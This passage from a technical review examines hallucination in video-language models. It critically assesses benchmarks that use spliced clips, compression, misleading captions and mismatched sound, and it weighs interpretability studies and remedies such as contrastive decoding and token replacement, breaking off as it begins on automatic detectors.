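| Model | Described events that were wrong | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
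|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 percent | 15.3 percent | 19.1 percent |
| GPT-4o | 13.6 percent | 26.3 percent | 40.1 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.3 percent | 37.3 percent | 35.1 percent |
| Video-LLaVA | 52.4 percent | 78.2 percent | 85.9 percent |

An older Gemini model had refined the reference descriptions, which may have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates also include mistakes the models would have made without any insertion. To measure the effect of the insertion itself, Lee and colleagues gave three open models eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip.

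| Model | Wrong events, original video | Wrong events, with the extra frame | Inserted event omitted, clip alone | Inserted event omitted, combined video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3 percent | 52.3 percent | 80.8 percent | 90.7 percent |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3 percent | 47.9 percent | 68.4 percent | 83.0 percent |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9 percent | 26.6 percent | 56.0 percent | 58.4 percent |

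The share of wrong events rose by only two to four percentage points, and some of that rise could come from misreading the extra frame rather than from a preference for a coherent story. Omissions rose more, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the models disregarded the inserted clip to keep the story coherent. But the models saw eight frames of that clip when it was shown alone and only one in the combined video, and having less evidence could explain the omissions just as well. A fairer test would use one frame in both conditions.

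LLaVA-OneVision made more errors, and left out the inserted clip more often, when the clip closely resembled the rest of the video, which complicates the idea that a clash between the two causes the errors. An aeroplane in a hotel lobby may be easier to detect than a shot of a second hotel lobby, which the model can merge with the first. For Video-LLaVA, position mattered more than similarity, and clips inserted at the end caused the most problems.

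### Noise, compression and misleading captions

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, applied several kinds of damage to the same videos, which makes it possible to compare their effects. The test has 9,800 questions. Some ask what a video shows, and others also require outside knowledge, such as whether the steps of a repair are in a sensible order. The main measure is the resist rate:

resist rate = answers right both before and after the change / answers right before the change.

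If a model first answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 480 of those answers stay correct after the change, its resist rate is 80 percent. Answers that go from wrong to right don't count.

A resist rate below 100 percent doesn't prove that the change misled the model, because some of its first answers may have been lucky guesses. Suppose each question has four options and a model knows the answers to a share k and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)/4. If a harmless change makes it guess again, a quarter of the lucky answers survive, and the expected resist rate is

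(k + (1 − k)/16) / A.

For a model with 60 percent accuracy, this comes to 83 percent. The last row of the table gives this rough baseline for four models. The real questions have varying numbers of options, and a model may repeat its guesses, so actual rates can be higher. All figures are for questions about what the video shows.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
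| Accuracy before the change | 78.4 percent | 68.7 percent | 60.2 percent | 55.7 percent |
| Resist rate: compression | 94.2 percent | 94.0 percent | 80.2 percent | 82.9 percent |
| Resist rate: random noise | 85.9 percent | 80.1 percent | 83.6 percent | 78.5 percent |
| Resist rate: motion blur | 89.2 percent | 85.4 percent | 81.5 percent | 74.4 percent |
| Resist rate: garbled, mistimed subtitles | 96.2 percent | 95.8 percent | 97.5 percent | 94.1 percent |
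| Resist rate: injected captions | 91.4 percent | 82.3 percent | 71.8 percent | 71.5 percent |
| Resist rate: adversarial noise | 88.6 percent | 85.6 percent | 80.9 percent | 67.6 percent |
| Baseline if only lucky guesses change | 93 percent | 89 percent | 83 percent | 80 percent |

The injected captions contain four irrelevant sentences for every false statement written to contradict the right answer. They caused the largest loss of any change for nine of the twelve open models tested. Random noise, which simulates dim light or a poor camera sensor, caused the largest loss for both commercial models. Adversarial noise is a faint pattern designed to confuse vision encoders. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B to design it, which probably explains that model's low score.

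Yang and colleagues conclude that misleading evidence does more harm than a degraded picture. On average, this holds for questions that need outside knowledge. But for questions about the video's content, 8 of the 14 models had a higher average resist rate with misleading evidence than with a degraded picture, because garbled subtitles did almost no damage. The results for injected captions alone support the conclusion better than the average does.

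The researchers also shuffled or reversed the frames for questions that depend on the order of events. A video of a woman putting down a cup shows her picking it up when played backwards, so a model that uses the order should change its answer. Gemini 3 Flash changed 53.7 percent of its originally correct answers about the video's content, GPT-5.1 changed 31.8 percent and the older PLLaVA-13B changed 1.2 percent. On questions that need outside knowledge, eight open models never changed an originally correct answer. Many of those questions ask whether a procedure is in the right order, so a model that always answers yes would produce this result.

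**Text over the picture.** Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test of false captions in *When Text Hijacks Vision*. Their dataset, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples in three conditions: no added text, text that matches the scene and text that contradicts it. In one sample, a person secures wooden beams while the text describes someone cutting metal. In another, the text misdescribes a person's clothes. The false text appears on every frame and corresponds to one of the four answer options. The table shows accuracy on clips from three existing datasets when the text contradicts the scene.

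| Model | LLaVA-Video | Video-MME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8 percent | 60.1 percent | 61.9 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2 percent | 42.6 percent | 26.7 percent |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7 percent | 38.4 percent | 25.9 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6 percent | 34.7 percent | 15.7 percent |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8 percent | 28.4 percent | 12.1 percent |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 12.1 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The difficulty of the questions alone can't explain a score that low, so the false text must have drawn the model towards the wrong option.

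Qi and colleagues describe the weakness as pervasive across all the models, but judging by their figures, it hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's accuracy with contradictory text was within one percentage point of its overall accuracy on each dataset. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the gap was 16 to 23 points.

Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about the visual content raised its accuracy with false text on the LLaVA-Video clips only from 27.8 to 29.5 percent. Combining this instruction with fine-tuning raised it to 55.9 percent. The researchers' own system, which processes on-screen text and the scene separately, reached 77.1 percent, but only 42.6 percent on Video-MME. Its training clips also came from LLaVA-Video, which may partly explain the larger gain there.

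### More frames or more pixels

Sampling more frames can capture a tea tag that shows only briefly, and using more pixels per frame can make a small tag readable. If the number of visual tokens is fixed, a developer who samples more frames has to use fewer pixels for each one.

In *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between frame size and number of frames with Qwen3-VL-4B. They kept the input at about 5,760 visual tokens and shrank each frame to fit more of them. On Video-MME, which includes short and long videos, accuracy rose from 57.8 percent with 16 full-size frames to 64.4 percent with 256 frames at a quarter of the width and height.

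That average hides a difference between kinds of question. Reading text and recognising attributes suffered most when the researchers shrank the frames without adding more. They grouped these two categories together and compared several ways of spending the same number of tokens:

| Input | Text and attributes | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 frames at half size | 72.7 percent | 58.5 percent |
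| 256 frames at quarter size | 71.9 percent | 61.8 percent |
| 128 frames at quarter size, plus 8 at full size | 77.1 percent | 63.1 percent |

The eight sharp frames clearly improved accuracy on text and attributes. The system chose them for their relevance to the question and their variety, but evenly spaced frames did almost as well, at 76.6 percent. The difference between the first two rows is too small to show much. The researchers picked text and attributes because these categories had already lost the most accuracy on the same benchmark, so the results may exaggerate their sensitivity to resolution.

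This is the best evidence here that more pixels help with details such as a label. A tag twelve pixels wide shrinks to three pixels at quarter size, and a hundred extra frames at that size may still not make it readable. A green jacket covers a larger area, so shrinking the frame should affect it less, but none of these studies reports accuracy on garment colours at different resolutions.

More frames help most when the model would otherwise miss an event. NOAH's videos average more than three minutes, so eight frames are about 25 seconds apart. When mPLUG-Owl3 received 64 frames instead of 8, the share of wrong events in its descriptions fell from 36.7 to 21.5 percent. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's share fell from 43.1 to 34.4 percent with 32 frames, then rose to 36.7 percent with 64. But in MESH, extra frames made models worse at recognising people's appearance. The results are compatible because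 a new frame can reveal an event the model had missed, but may add only distraction if a person's clothes were already visible.

Sun and colleagues found a similar limit. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on short videos rose from 65.9 percent with 16 frames to 76.5 percent with 128, then dipped slightly with 256. Going from 128 to 256 frames turned 23 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right. Across four models and four sets of questions, the models answered 12.5 to 25.5 percent of questions correctly with fewer frames or no video, but incorrectly with more frames. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The software always picked the most probable answer, and a second run on the original videos reproduced every prediction, so random word choice can't explain the changes.

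In a few cases that the researchers examined frame by frame, the added material seemed to compete with the relevant evidence. A model used a number from an earlier moment instead of the one the question was about, or it missed a briefly visible object amid the main scene.

Changing the resolution also had a mixed effect. With 64 frames, accuracy was 74.6 percent at the best of four resolutions. Picking the best resolution for each question in hindsight would have raised it to 80.0 percent, though part of that gain comes from having four chances to guess correctly.

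The best setting also depends on the model's design. According to *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026), eight models, including some from the Qwen-VL family, effectively add pairs of frames together before processing them. If the two frames come from different scenes, the result resembles a double exposure. Processing each frame separately doubled the number of tokens and raised accuracy on sparsely sampled videos by 2.4 to 3.8 points in three of these models. On densely sampled videos, cutting the resolution reduced the accuracy of Qwen-VL models no more than cutting frames did, but InternVL did better with fewer frames at full resolution.

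### Sound that conflicts with the picture

Many models now process the soundtrack as well as the frames. If a dog barks outside the room, the sound is evidence that a dog is nearby, but not that it is visible. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tested six early models on this distinction with 1,136 questions about whether something audible was also visible. Half the correct answers were "yes". The models answered the questions first with sound and picture, then with the picture alone.

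Five of the six models did better without the sound. OneLLM's accuracy rose from 53.7 to 76.5 percent and PandaGPT's from 58.5 to 65.0 percent. Most of the others stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and Video-LLaMA said "yes" almost every time with or without sound. Neither OneLLM nor PandaGPT was trained on sound and picture together, so their results may show what happens when a developer adds a sound input without training the model to use it. The test covers barking, bells and similar sounds but not speech, so it wouldn't show whether a model reports seeing a coffee because someone off camera asks for one.

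Later work finds that mismatched sound misleads some models but hardly changes what others say about the picture. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested models on videos whose soundtracks didn't match the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15 to 25 percent of their accuracy on questions about the picture and the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly ignored the false sounds, so its answers about the picture hardly changed, but its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1 and 4 percent.

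*Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (Seth, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in the opposite direction with 1,000 questions about 300 first-person videos. Qwen2.5 Omni correctly answered 56.2 percent of questions about real sounds from the camera wearer's actions, but 27.3 percent of those about plausible sounds that were absent. In one video without audible music, VideoLLaMA2 said that music was coming from the person's handbag. Some questions, such as "Where is the hissing sound coming from?", assume that the sound exists, so the errors also reflect the tendency to accept false premises that ClueProbe found. Qwen2.5 Omni also wrote the initial sound descriptions for the dataset, though people reviewed the final questions.

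*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports a more even split. Before any training on examples where image and sound conflict, a model's answers followed the image in 56.6 percent of 510 such cases and the sound in 42.8 percent.

### Comparing the changes

False text is the most damaging change for open models. It had the largest effect on most of them in INFACT and pushed two open models below random guessing in VisualTextTrap. In INFACT, random noise hurt the two commercial models most on questions about the video's content, while injected captions hurt them most on questions that need outside knowledge. Most experiments with spliced clips and mismatched sound used older or smaller models, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

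INFACT and VisualTextTrap report effects of different sizes. With injected captions, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 71.5 percent of its correct answers in INFACT but answered only 12 to 28 percent of questions correctly in VisualTextTrap. The measures differ, since INFACT's resist rate leaves out questions that the model got wrong from the start. The captions also differ, as INFACT puts them on parts of the video and most of them are irrelevant, while VisualTextTrap puts a false answer on every frame. A single wrong subtitle in an ordinary clip is probably closer to the INFACT test.

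On-screen text in real footage is also usually true. News captions, shop signs and labels, such as the one on a tea tag, are often the best evidence of what a scene shows, and a model that ignored them would describe many clips less accurately. VisualTextTrap's matching captions are a necessary control because they show whether a model has learned to ignore all text.

Compression is the most realistic of the changes, since video platforms routinely shrink files. INFACT compressed videos to about 15 percent of their original size, and the two commercial models still got 94 percent of their previously correct answers right. Splices are common in adverts and television, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their composites look less natural than real footage. Nearly half of AVHBench's videos have a soundtrack from another video, a combination a home camera would never record.

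VidPair-Halluc comes closest to the experiment with two drinks, but its scenes are entirely artificial. Editing a real clip would be better, because the tea could become coffee while the woman and the lobby stayed the same. Huang and colleagues rejected this approach because the video-editing tools they examined were too unstable in complex scenes.

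## Evidence from inside the models and from retraining them

Changing the footage can show whether an answer depends on the picture, but not where in the model a detail went wrong. To locate the error, researchers have measured the internal values of open models while the models answer. They have also altered or retrained models to see whether the errors become rarer.

Many of the measurements concern attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input as it writes each word. For every new word, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. If a model wrote "coffee" while nearly all its attention to the video went to a frame in which an arm hid the cup, that might explain the error, but the weights wouldn't prove it. Heavy weight on a frame that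 showed the tea tag wouldn't guarantee that the model recognised the tag, either.

### Attention that settles on a few frames

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSight*, link hallucination to "temporal attention collapse", in which a model concentrates on a single frame or on a stretch of video where little changes. (They are not the team that compared evenly spaced and random frames.) They measure it with entropy. If aₜ is the share of the video's attention that goes to frame t, averaged over the answer, then

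S = −Σ aₜ log aₜ.

Four frames with equal shares give a score of 1.39. If one frame has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the score falls to 0.17. The full measure adds the same quantity for segments of the video.

The SmartSight method has a model start ten answers and finish only the one with the most evenly spread attention. It judges each answer at the point where the model's attention to the video drops relative to its attention to the text already written. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it stopped the rejected answers after about a fifth of their full length on average.

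On Vript-HAL, a test that compares descriptions with human references, this model scored 41.2 out of 100 with one of the ten answers picked at random and 50.0 with the answer picked by attention, so the attention measure carries information about quality. But the model scored 47.9 by always writing the most probable word, so picking by attention gained only about two points over ordinary use.

Even that gain came from fewer omissions, not fewer false claims. The Vript-HAL score combines recall, which falls when a description leaves things out, with precision, which falls when it gets things wrong. With SmartSight, recall rose from 35.6 to 38.5 percent, while precision fell from 75.0 to 73.8 percent. The two other models with published precision figures showed the same pattern. A model probably spreads its attention over more frames when its description covers more of the video, so the attention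 measure may partly select for coverage. But in *MultiToP*, Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran SmartSight on Video-LLaVA-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and precision rose in both.

Collapse and hallucination are correlated, but SmartSight chooses between answers without changing the attention behind them, so it doesn't test whether collapse causes hallucination. An unclear video might cause both.

### Attention heads that fail to tell moments apart

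Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability*, altered a model's attention directly. They studied TimeChat, which is designed to locate events in videos, using the reworded questions from Jung and colleagues' consistency test.

A few heads in TimeChat's middle layers attend far more to the video than the other heads do. For each of these heads, Li and colleagues calculated the share of its video attention that fell within the true time of an event. If the woman drinks from second 2 to second 6 and 30 percent of a head's video attention falls on those seconds, the head's share is 0.3.

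Higher attention shares went with higher consistency scores (correlation 0.48). But the score multiplies the accuracy of the first answer by that of the second, so a model that gives the same wrong time twice scores zero. The correlation therefore links attention to getting both answers right, a stricter standard than consistency alone.

To test for a cause, the researchers replaced part of each head's attention A with attention spread evenly over the correct frames:

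new attention = (1 − α) × A + α × A(correct).

Small values of α improved TimeChat's answers to the original questions, the reworded questions and questions about videos in which the event had moved. Replacing the attention completely had mixed effects:

| | Original attention | Attention fully replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the right moment | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Overlap with the true time, original question | 65.8 percent | 63.2 percent |
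| Overlap, reworded question | 81.8 percent | 78.5 percent |
| Overlap, event moved | 41.4 percent | 44.2 percent |

This is causal evidence, because only the attention changed. But these heads have limited influence, since the model still got many of the times wrong even when the intervention used the correct answer to direct their attention.

Li and colleagues then retrained TimeChat with a penalty that pushed its heads to separate relevant moments from irrelevant ones. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this raised the share of events the model located correctly from 76.2 to 83.3 percent, and the share it located correctly both before and after rewording from 69.2 to 75.0 percent. The model was no more stable under rewording, however. Among the events it located correctly the first time, agreement after rewording was about the same with ordinary training (90.8 percent) as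 with the penalty (90.1 percent). Consistency on follow-up questions about whether the event happened at the time the model had named did improve, from 58.8 to about 63.5 percent.

SmartSight rejects answers that rely on a few frames, while Li and colleagues train a model to focus on the relevant ones. Both approaches can help if concentrated attention is harmful only when it falls on the wrong frames, but entropy doesn't measure whether the frames are the right ones. If the tea tag appeared in a single frame, an answer that relied on that frame could be right and still get a low SmartSight score. Li and colleagues' task was to locate events in time, so their results don't show how attention affects the way a model names drinks or colours.

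### Traces of a language prior

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to predict something about the model's behaviour. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether those values show that an answer is based on expectations instead of the picture. The study used still images and followed up an earlier finding by Asadi and colleagues that models describe pictures they never received.

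The researchers asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without it. They also had a language model reword each question four times, and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. The image and the meaning of the question were the same in both, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

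The table gives accuracy across three sets of questions, two of them medical. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answer only | 64.9 percent | 52.2 percent |
| Internal values with the image | 72.2 percent | 61.2 percent |
| Difference between internal values with and without the image | 91.8 percent | 77.4 percent |

The internal values contain information that the wording of the answer doesn't, but the advantage is only seven to nine points. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came from comparing answers with and without the image, and the probe had access to a similar comparison.

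The labels are also imperfect, because a model that clearly saw a tea tag would be labeled as relying on its prior if it would have guessed "tea" without seeing it. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their central result correlational because they did not change the internal values to see whether the answers changed.

They suggest that two different processes produce these answers. In one, the model works out an answer from the question alone. In the other, the question leads it to form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. To distinguish them, the researchers measured how much the question raised the probability of the correct answer:

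PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on a general test of university subjects but −0.41 on questions about X-rays and other medical scans. The wording of the scan questions didn't help the model find the right answer, but the model still gave many mirage-like answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that this is a sign of imagined pictures.

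### The right detail in the wrong part of the video

In a long video, a model can recognise a green jacket correctly but attach it to the wrong person or scene. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this "semantic aggregation hallucination" (SAH) in *ELV-Halluc*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their test uses 200 videos averaging 11 minutes, each with two to ten separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast.

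Each question gives a time range and a detailed caption and asks whether the caption is totally correct. In one example from the supplement to *ELV-Halluc*, a reporter in a white shirt tastes ice cream. One false caption puts the reporter in a dark suit and striped tie, details taken from another part of the broadcast. Another puts the reporter in a green jacket invented by GPT-4o. For scoring, the test pairs the true caption with each false one in turn.

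If a model mixes up events, it should find borrowed details harder to reject than invented ones. The measure is

SAH ratio = (accuracy on invented details − accuracy on borrowed details) / (1 − accuracy on borrowed details).

The ratio divides the difference in accuracy by the error rate on borrowed details, so it estimates the share of those errors that comes from mixing up events. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 14.4 percent of pairs right with borrowed details and 22.0 percent with invented ones. Dividing the 7.6-point difference by the 85.6 percent error rate gives a ratio of about 9 percent.

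The ratio is higher for visual details, which include colours, shapes, positions and on-screen text. The fourth column below applies the formula to the published accuracies for those details alone.

| Model | Borrowed visual details, pairs right | Invented visual details, pairs right | SAH ratio, visual details | SAH ratio, all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 percent | 58.0 percent | 20.8 percent | 9.8 percent |
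| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.0 percent | 35.5 percent | 15.1 percent | 5.8 percent |
| InternVL3-78B | 25.0 percent | 31.2 percent | 8.3 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.5 percent | 24.5 percent | 9.6 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 percent | 26.0 percent | 17.6 percent | 8.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.7 percent | 1.0 percent |

By this estimate, mixing up events explains at most about a fifth of these models' errors on borrowed visual details. (Gemini 2.5 Flash also drafted the captions, which may have raised its accuracy.)

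The overall ratio can hide large differences between kinds of detail. Qwen2.5-VL-32B looks nearly immune at 0.2 percent only because two opposite differences cancelled out. The model did 8 points worse on borrowed visual details than on invented ones, and 8 points better on borrowed statements about a situation or outcome.

A system can also have a low ratio because it gets almost everything wrong. One that accepted every caption would have a ratio and an accuracy of zero. Random guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right, but GPT-4o got about 9 percent, probably because it often gave the true and false captions the same answer. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5 percent for its EVA system, but Gong and colleagues got −0.5 percent when they ran it, with an accuracy of only 0.6 percent.

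The method also assumes that borrowed and invented details are equally plausible in themselves. That may be wrong, because details from elsewhere in a news broadcast are likely to suit a news broadcast. A model could therefore accept the dark suit because it fits the setting, without having noticed it in the other segment.

Two further results support the idea that models mix up events. For the four models that Lu and colleagues examined, the ratio rose with the number of events in a video but not with the video's length. Models that were better at locating events in time also tended to have a lower ratio (a correlation of 0.74).

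The evidence from attention is weaker. The supplement reports how far Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average point of attention drifted from the right segment in the last ten layers: 0.115 for borrowed details and 0.058 for invented ones. According to the formula, the unit is one sampled frame, so even the larger drift is little more than a tenth of the distance between neighbouring frames. Visual details also showed less drift than general statements, although they had a higher SAH ratio. If drift caused the errors, visual details would probably show more of it.

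Gong and colleagues directly tested whether models answer more accurately when given the right segment of a video. They used 2,522 questions about 227 long videos, in which the relevant evidence typically lasted ten seconds. Three open systems answered 46.6 to 49.3 percent of the questions correctly when given the segment with the evidence, and 29.0 to 31.4 percent when given a random segment of the same length.

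Within the right segment, removing or replacing half the frames lowered accuracy by no more than about five points. Frames from elsewhere in the same video lowered accuracy more than missing frames did, which suggests that misleading evidence causes errors beyond those caused by a lack of evidence. Making the segment up to eight times longer barely lowered accuracy, so the segment didn't need to be exact. This result matters little for a ten-second clip, where the whole video is already a short segment.

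### Subtracting what the model expects

Another way to test a suspected cause is to counteract it. If "coffee" comes mainly from a language prior, its score should stay high when the picture is damaged. Contrastive decoding uses this idea by calculating the scores for each possible next word twice:

final score = (1 + α) × score with the real video − α × score with the damaged video.

Suppose the real clip gives "coffee" 2.4 and "tea" 2.0, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With a blurred clip, "coffee" scores 2.2 and "tea" only 0.8. If α is 1, the final scores are

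coffee: 2 × 2.4 − 2.2 = 2.6

tea: 2 × 2.0 − 0.8 = 3.2.

With these invented scores, "tea" now has a probability of about 0.65. The same calculation could replace a correct "coffee" with "tea", because an expected word can also be true. To limit this risk, the method usually excludes words that score too low with the real video. TriCD, the method tested on OmniVCHall, is a more elaborate version of this method.

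In *MHBench*, Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to errors about movement. MHBench contains 1,200 short videos of 20 types of action. Some show an action such as opening a book, some show the opposite action, and some show the objects without a completed action. A model that describes a book as opening whenever a book appears will fail on the last two kinds.

Their method, MotionCD, uses the average of the scores for the video played forwards and backwards as the damaged version. The formula then simplifies to

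final score = (1 + α/2) × score forwards − (α/2) × score backwards.

The researchers set α to 20, which makes the final score 11 times the forward score minus 10 times the backward score. This would usually not affect the choice between tea and coffee, because the cup looks the same in both directions. If "coffee" scores 2.4 and "tea" 2.0 each time, the final scores are still 2.4 and 2.0. But the formula magnifies small differences between the forward and backward scores. If "coffee" scored 2.5 backward, its final score would fall to 1.4 and "tea" would win.

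The results on MHBench varied by model:

| Model | Pairs of yes-or-no questions right, before and after | Score on three-option questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2-Mistral | 19.4 to 36.3 percent | 50.1 to 65.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 7.5 to 10.4 percent | 30.8 to 33.9 |
| VideoChat2 | 31.5 to 29.2 percent | 34.9 to 40.9 |

Kong and colleagues had chosen the settings by testing VideoChat2-Mistral, which also gained the most.

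**A working remedy doesn't prove the cause.** MotionCD's design assumes that models rely on static appearance and ignore movement. But adding ordinary visual noise to the frames, which doesn't specifically target movement, also raised VideoChat2-Mistral's score on pairs, from 19.4 to 30.0 percent. Repeating a single frame removes all movement but keeps the objects. If the assumption fully explained the errors, subtracting the scores from that version should have helped. But the score on pairs fell to 9.7 percent, although the score on three-option questions rose a little.

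Another possible explanation is that MotionCD makes models answer "no" more often, which it could do without improving their grasp of movement at all. In Gao and colleagues' tests on VideoHallucer, it shifted two models' answers in this direction. Video-LLaVA-7B originally answered "yes" too often, by 38 percentage points. MotionCD cut the excess to 27 points, and the model's score rose from 16.4 to 23.2 percent. Qwen3-VL-4B already answered "yes" too rarely, by 9 points. MotionCD widened that gap to 19 points, and the score fell from 47.7 to 42.8 percent. The shift helps a model that answers "yes" too often but harms one that already does so too rarely.

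### Replacing unreliable visual tokens

Gao and colleagues' own method, MultiToP, changes the visual tokens before the language model uses them. A small added network uses the visual tokens and the question to select which tokens to replace. It replaces them all with copies of one new token, which it calculates from the average of the visual tokens and the context. The researchers trained this network on 3,000 examples with correct answers and left the original model unchanged. For Qwen3-VL-4B, they aimed to replace 20 percent of the tokens.

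| Measure | Qwen3-VL-4B, before and after | Video-LLaVA-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer score | 47.7 to 57.6 percent | 16.4 to 24.1 percent |
| Vript-HAL precision | 63.0 to 70.7 percent | 54.0 to 68.3 percent |
| Vript-HAL recall | 27.0 to 48.2 percent | 25.5 to 26.6 percent |

Precision rose in both models, so a smaller share of the details in their descriptions was false. This is the clearest reduction in such errors among the methods here that don't retrain the model itself.

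The improvement fits the theory that a few bad tokens mislead the language model, but doesn't establish it. Replacing tokens adds no new visual detail, so it is hard to see why doing so would nearly double Qwen3-VL-4B's recall. The shared token may also act as a learned instruction, such as to write fuller descriptions in the style of the training answers. One part of the training encourages the network to keep tokens from informative frames. Without that part, the VideoHallucer score was still 56.4 percent, so it accounts for only about 1 of the 10 points gained. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens with the learned token would test the theory better.

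A remedy can also work in a different component from the one where the error began. MultiToP improved answers by changing the visual tokens but not the language model, while ClueProbe's fine-tuning improved them without changing the vision encoder. A later component can learn to compensate for an earlier one, and the reverse is also possible.

### What models learn from false captions

Researchers could directly test whether errors in machine-written captions pass into a model by training two copies of it on the same videos. One copy would get correct captions, and the other would get captions in which a known share of the mentions of tea had been changed to coffee. If the second copy then called tea coffee more often than the first in new videos, the captions would be the cause.

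Gao and colleagues' comparison of training datasets is much less direct. They trained MultiToP's added network for Video-LLaVA-7B on equal amounts of data from three sources:

| Training data | Vript-HAL score | Accuracy on ActivityNet-QA, a general video test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 40.9 percent |
| LLaVA-Hound | 38.0 | 48.5 percent |
| ShareGPT4Video | 42.2 | 46.1 percent |
| LLaVA-Video-178K | 36.4 | 44.4 percent |

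The choice of data matters, and the best source for descriptions was not the best for general questions. But the datasets differ in many ways besides their error rates. The language model also stayed fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would learn a wrong word from a caption.

Preference training offers a more controlled comparison, though it tests the effect of false captions that a model learns to avoid. It adjusts the model to favor one of two answers to the same request. Lu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer corrected captions over false ones. One copy learned from 4,000 pairs with borrowed details, another from 4,000 with invented details, and a third from both sets.

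| False details in the rejected captions | ELV-Halluc accuracy | SAH ratio | Video-MME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 15.9 percent | 8.3 percent | 61.9 percent |
| Borrowed from the same video | 16.2 percent | 6.0 percent | 62.3 percent |
| Invented | 16.0 percent | 8.6 percent | 62.8 percent |
| Both | 16.4 percent | 8.4 percent | 62.4 percent |

Only the training with borrowed details lowered the ratio, which suggests that the kind of false detail in the training captions matters. The ratio fell by 27.7 percent in relative terms, and the same copy of the model gained 0.4 points on Video-MME, a general test. The paper's summary pairs the 27.7 percent reduction with a gain of 0.9 points on Video-MME, but that gain came from a different copy.

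Actual errors also fell only slightly. The published averages imply that accuracy on borrowed details rose from about 12.3 to 13.6 percent, while accuracy on invented details fell from about 19.5 to 18.8 percent. Part of the improvement in the ratio therefore came from the model getting worse at rejecting invented details. The ratio also depends on the test setup. For the same model without preference training, Lu and colleagues report a ratio of 8.8 percent in their main results and 8.3 percent in this experiment, while Gong and colleagues measured 5.1 percent.

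### Costs to general ability

A model can make fewer false claims by becoming less useful, so researchers also run tests of general ability. Sun and colleagues measured how two earlier contrastive methods, VCD and TCD, affect performance on Video-MMMU, which tests how well models learn from professional videos. VCD distorts the picture with noise, and TCD alters the video over time.

| Model | No remedy | TCD | VCD | SmartSight |
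|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.7 percent | 44.7 percent | 45.5 percent | 47.6 percent |
| Video-R1 | 48.6 percent | 46.6 percent | 47.5 percent | 51.9 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.1 percent | 49.9 percent | 45.3 percent | 52.2 percent |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much, but VCD lowered the largest model's score by almost seven points. It also made that model's descriptions worse, reducing its Vript-HAL score from 59.1 to 57.2, although it had slightly improved the 7B version's score on the same test. A method that helps a small model may therefore harm a larger one from the same family.

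MultiToP did not reduce the model's general ability on the tests that Gao and colleagues ran. Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 46.7 to 47.2 percent on Video-MMMU and from 61.2 to 62.2 percent on ActivityNet-QA. MultiToP added less than 1 percent to the time Qwen3-VL-4B took to write each word, while MotionCD, which has to process the video forwards and backwards, multiplied that time by 2.4.

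## How well automatic detectors find the errors

A detector checks whether a video supports a statement. Software could run one on each claim in a finished description, then delete the doubtful claims or warn the user about them. Many detectors need only the video and the text, so they can also check descriptions from closed systems such as Gemini.

### Matching words to frames

The cheapest detectors measure how similar the text is to the picture. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *EMScore*, use CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when the two match. (They are not the team behind *OACap*.) The method computes a vector for every frame and every word, then makes two comparisons:

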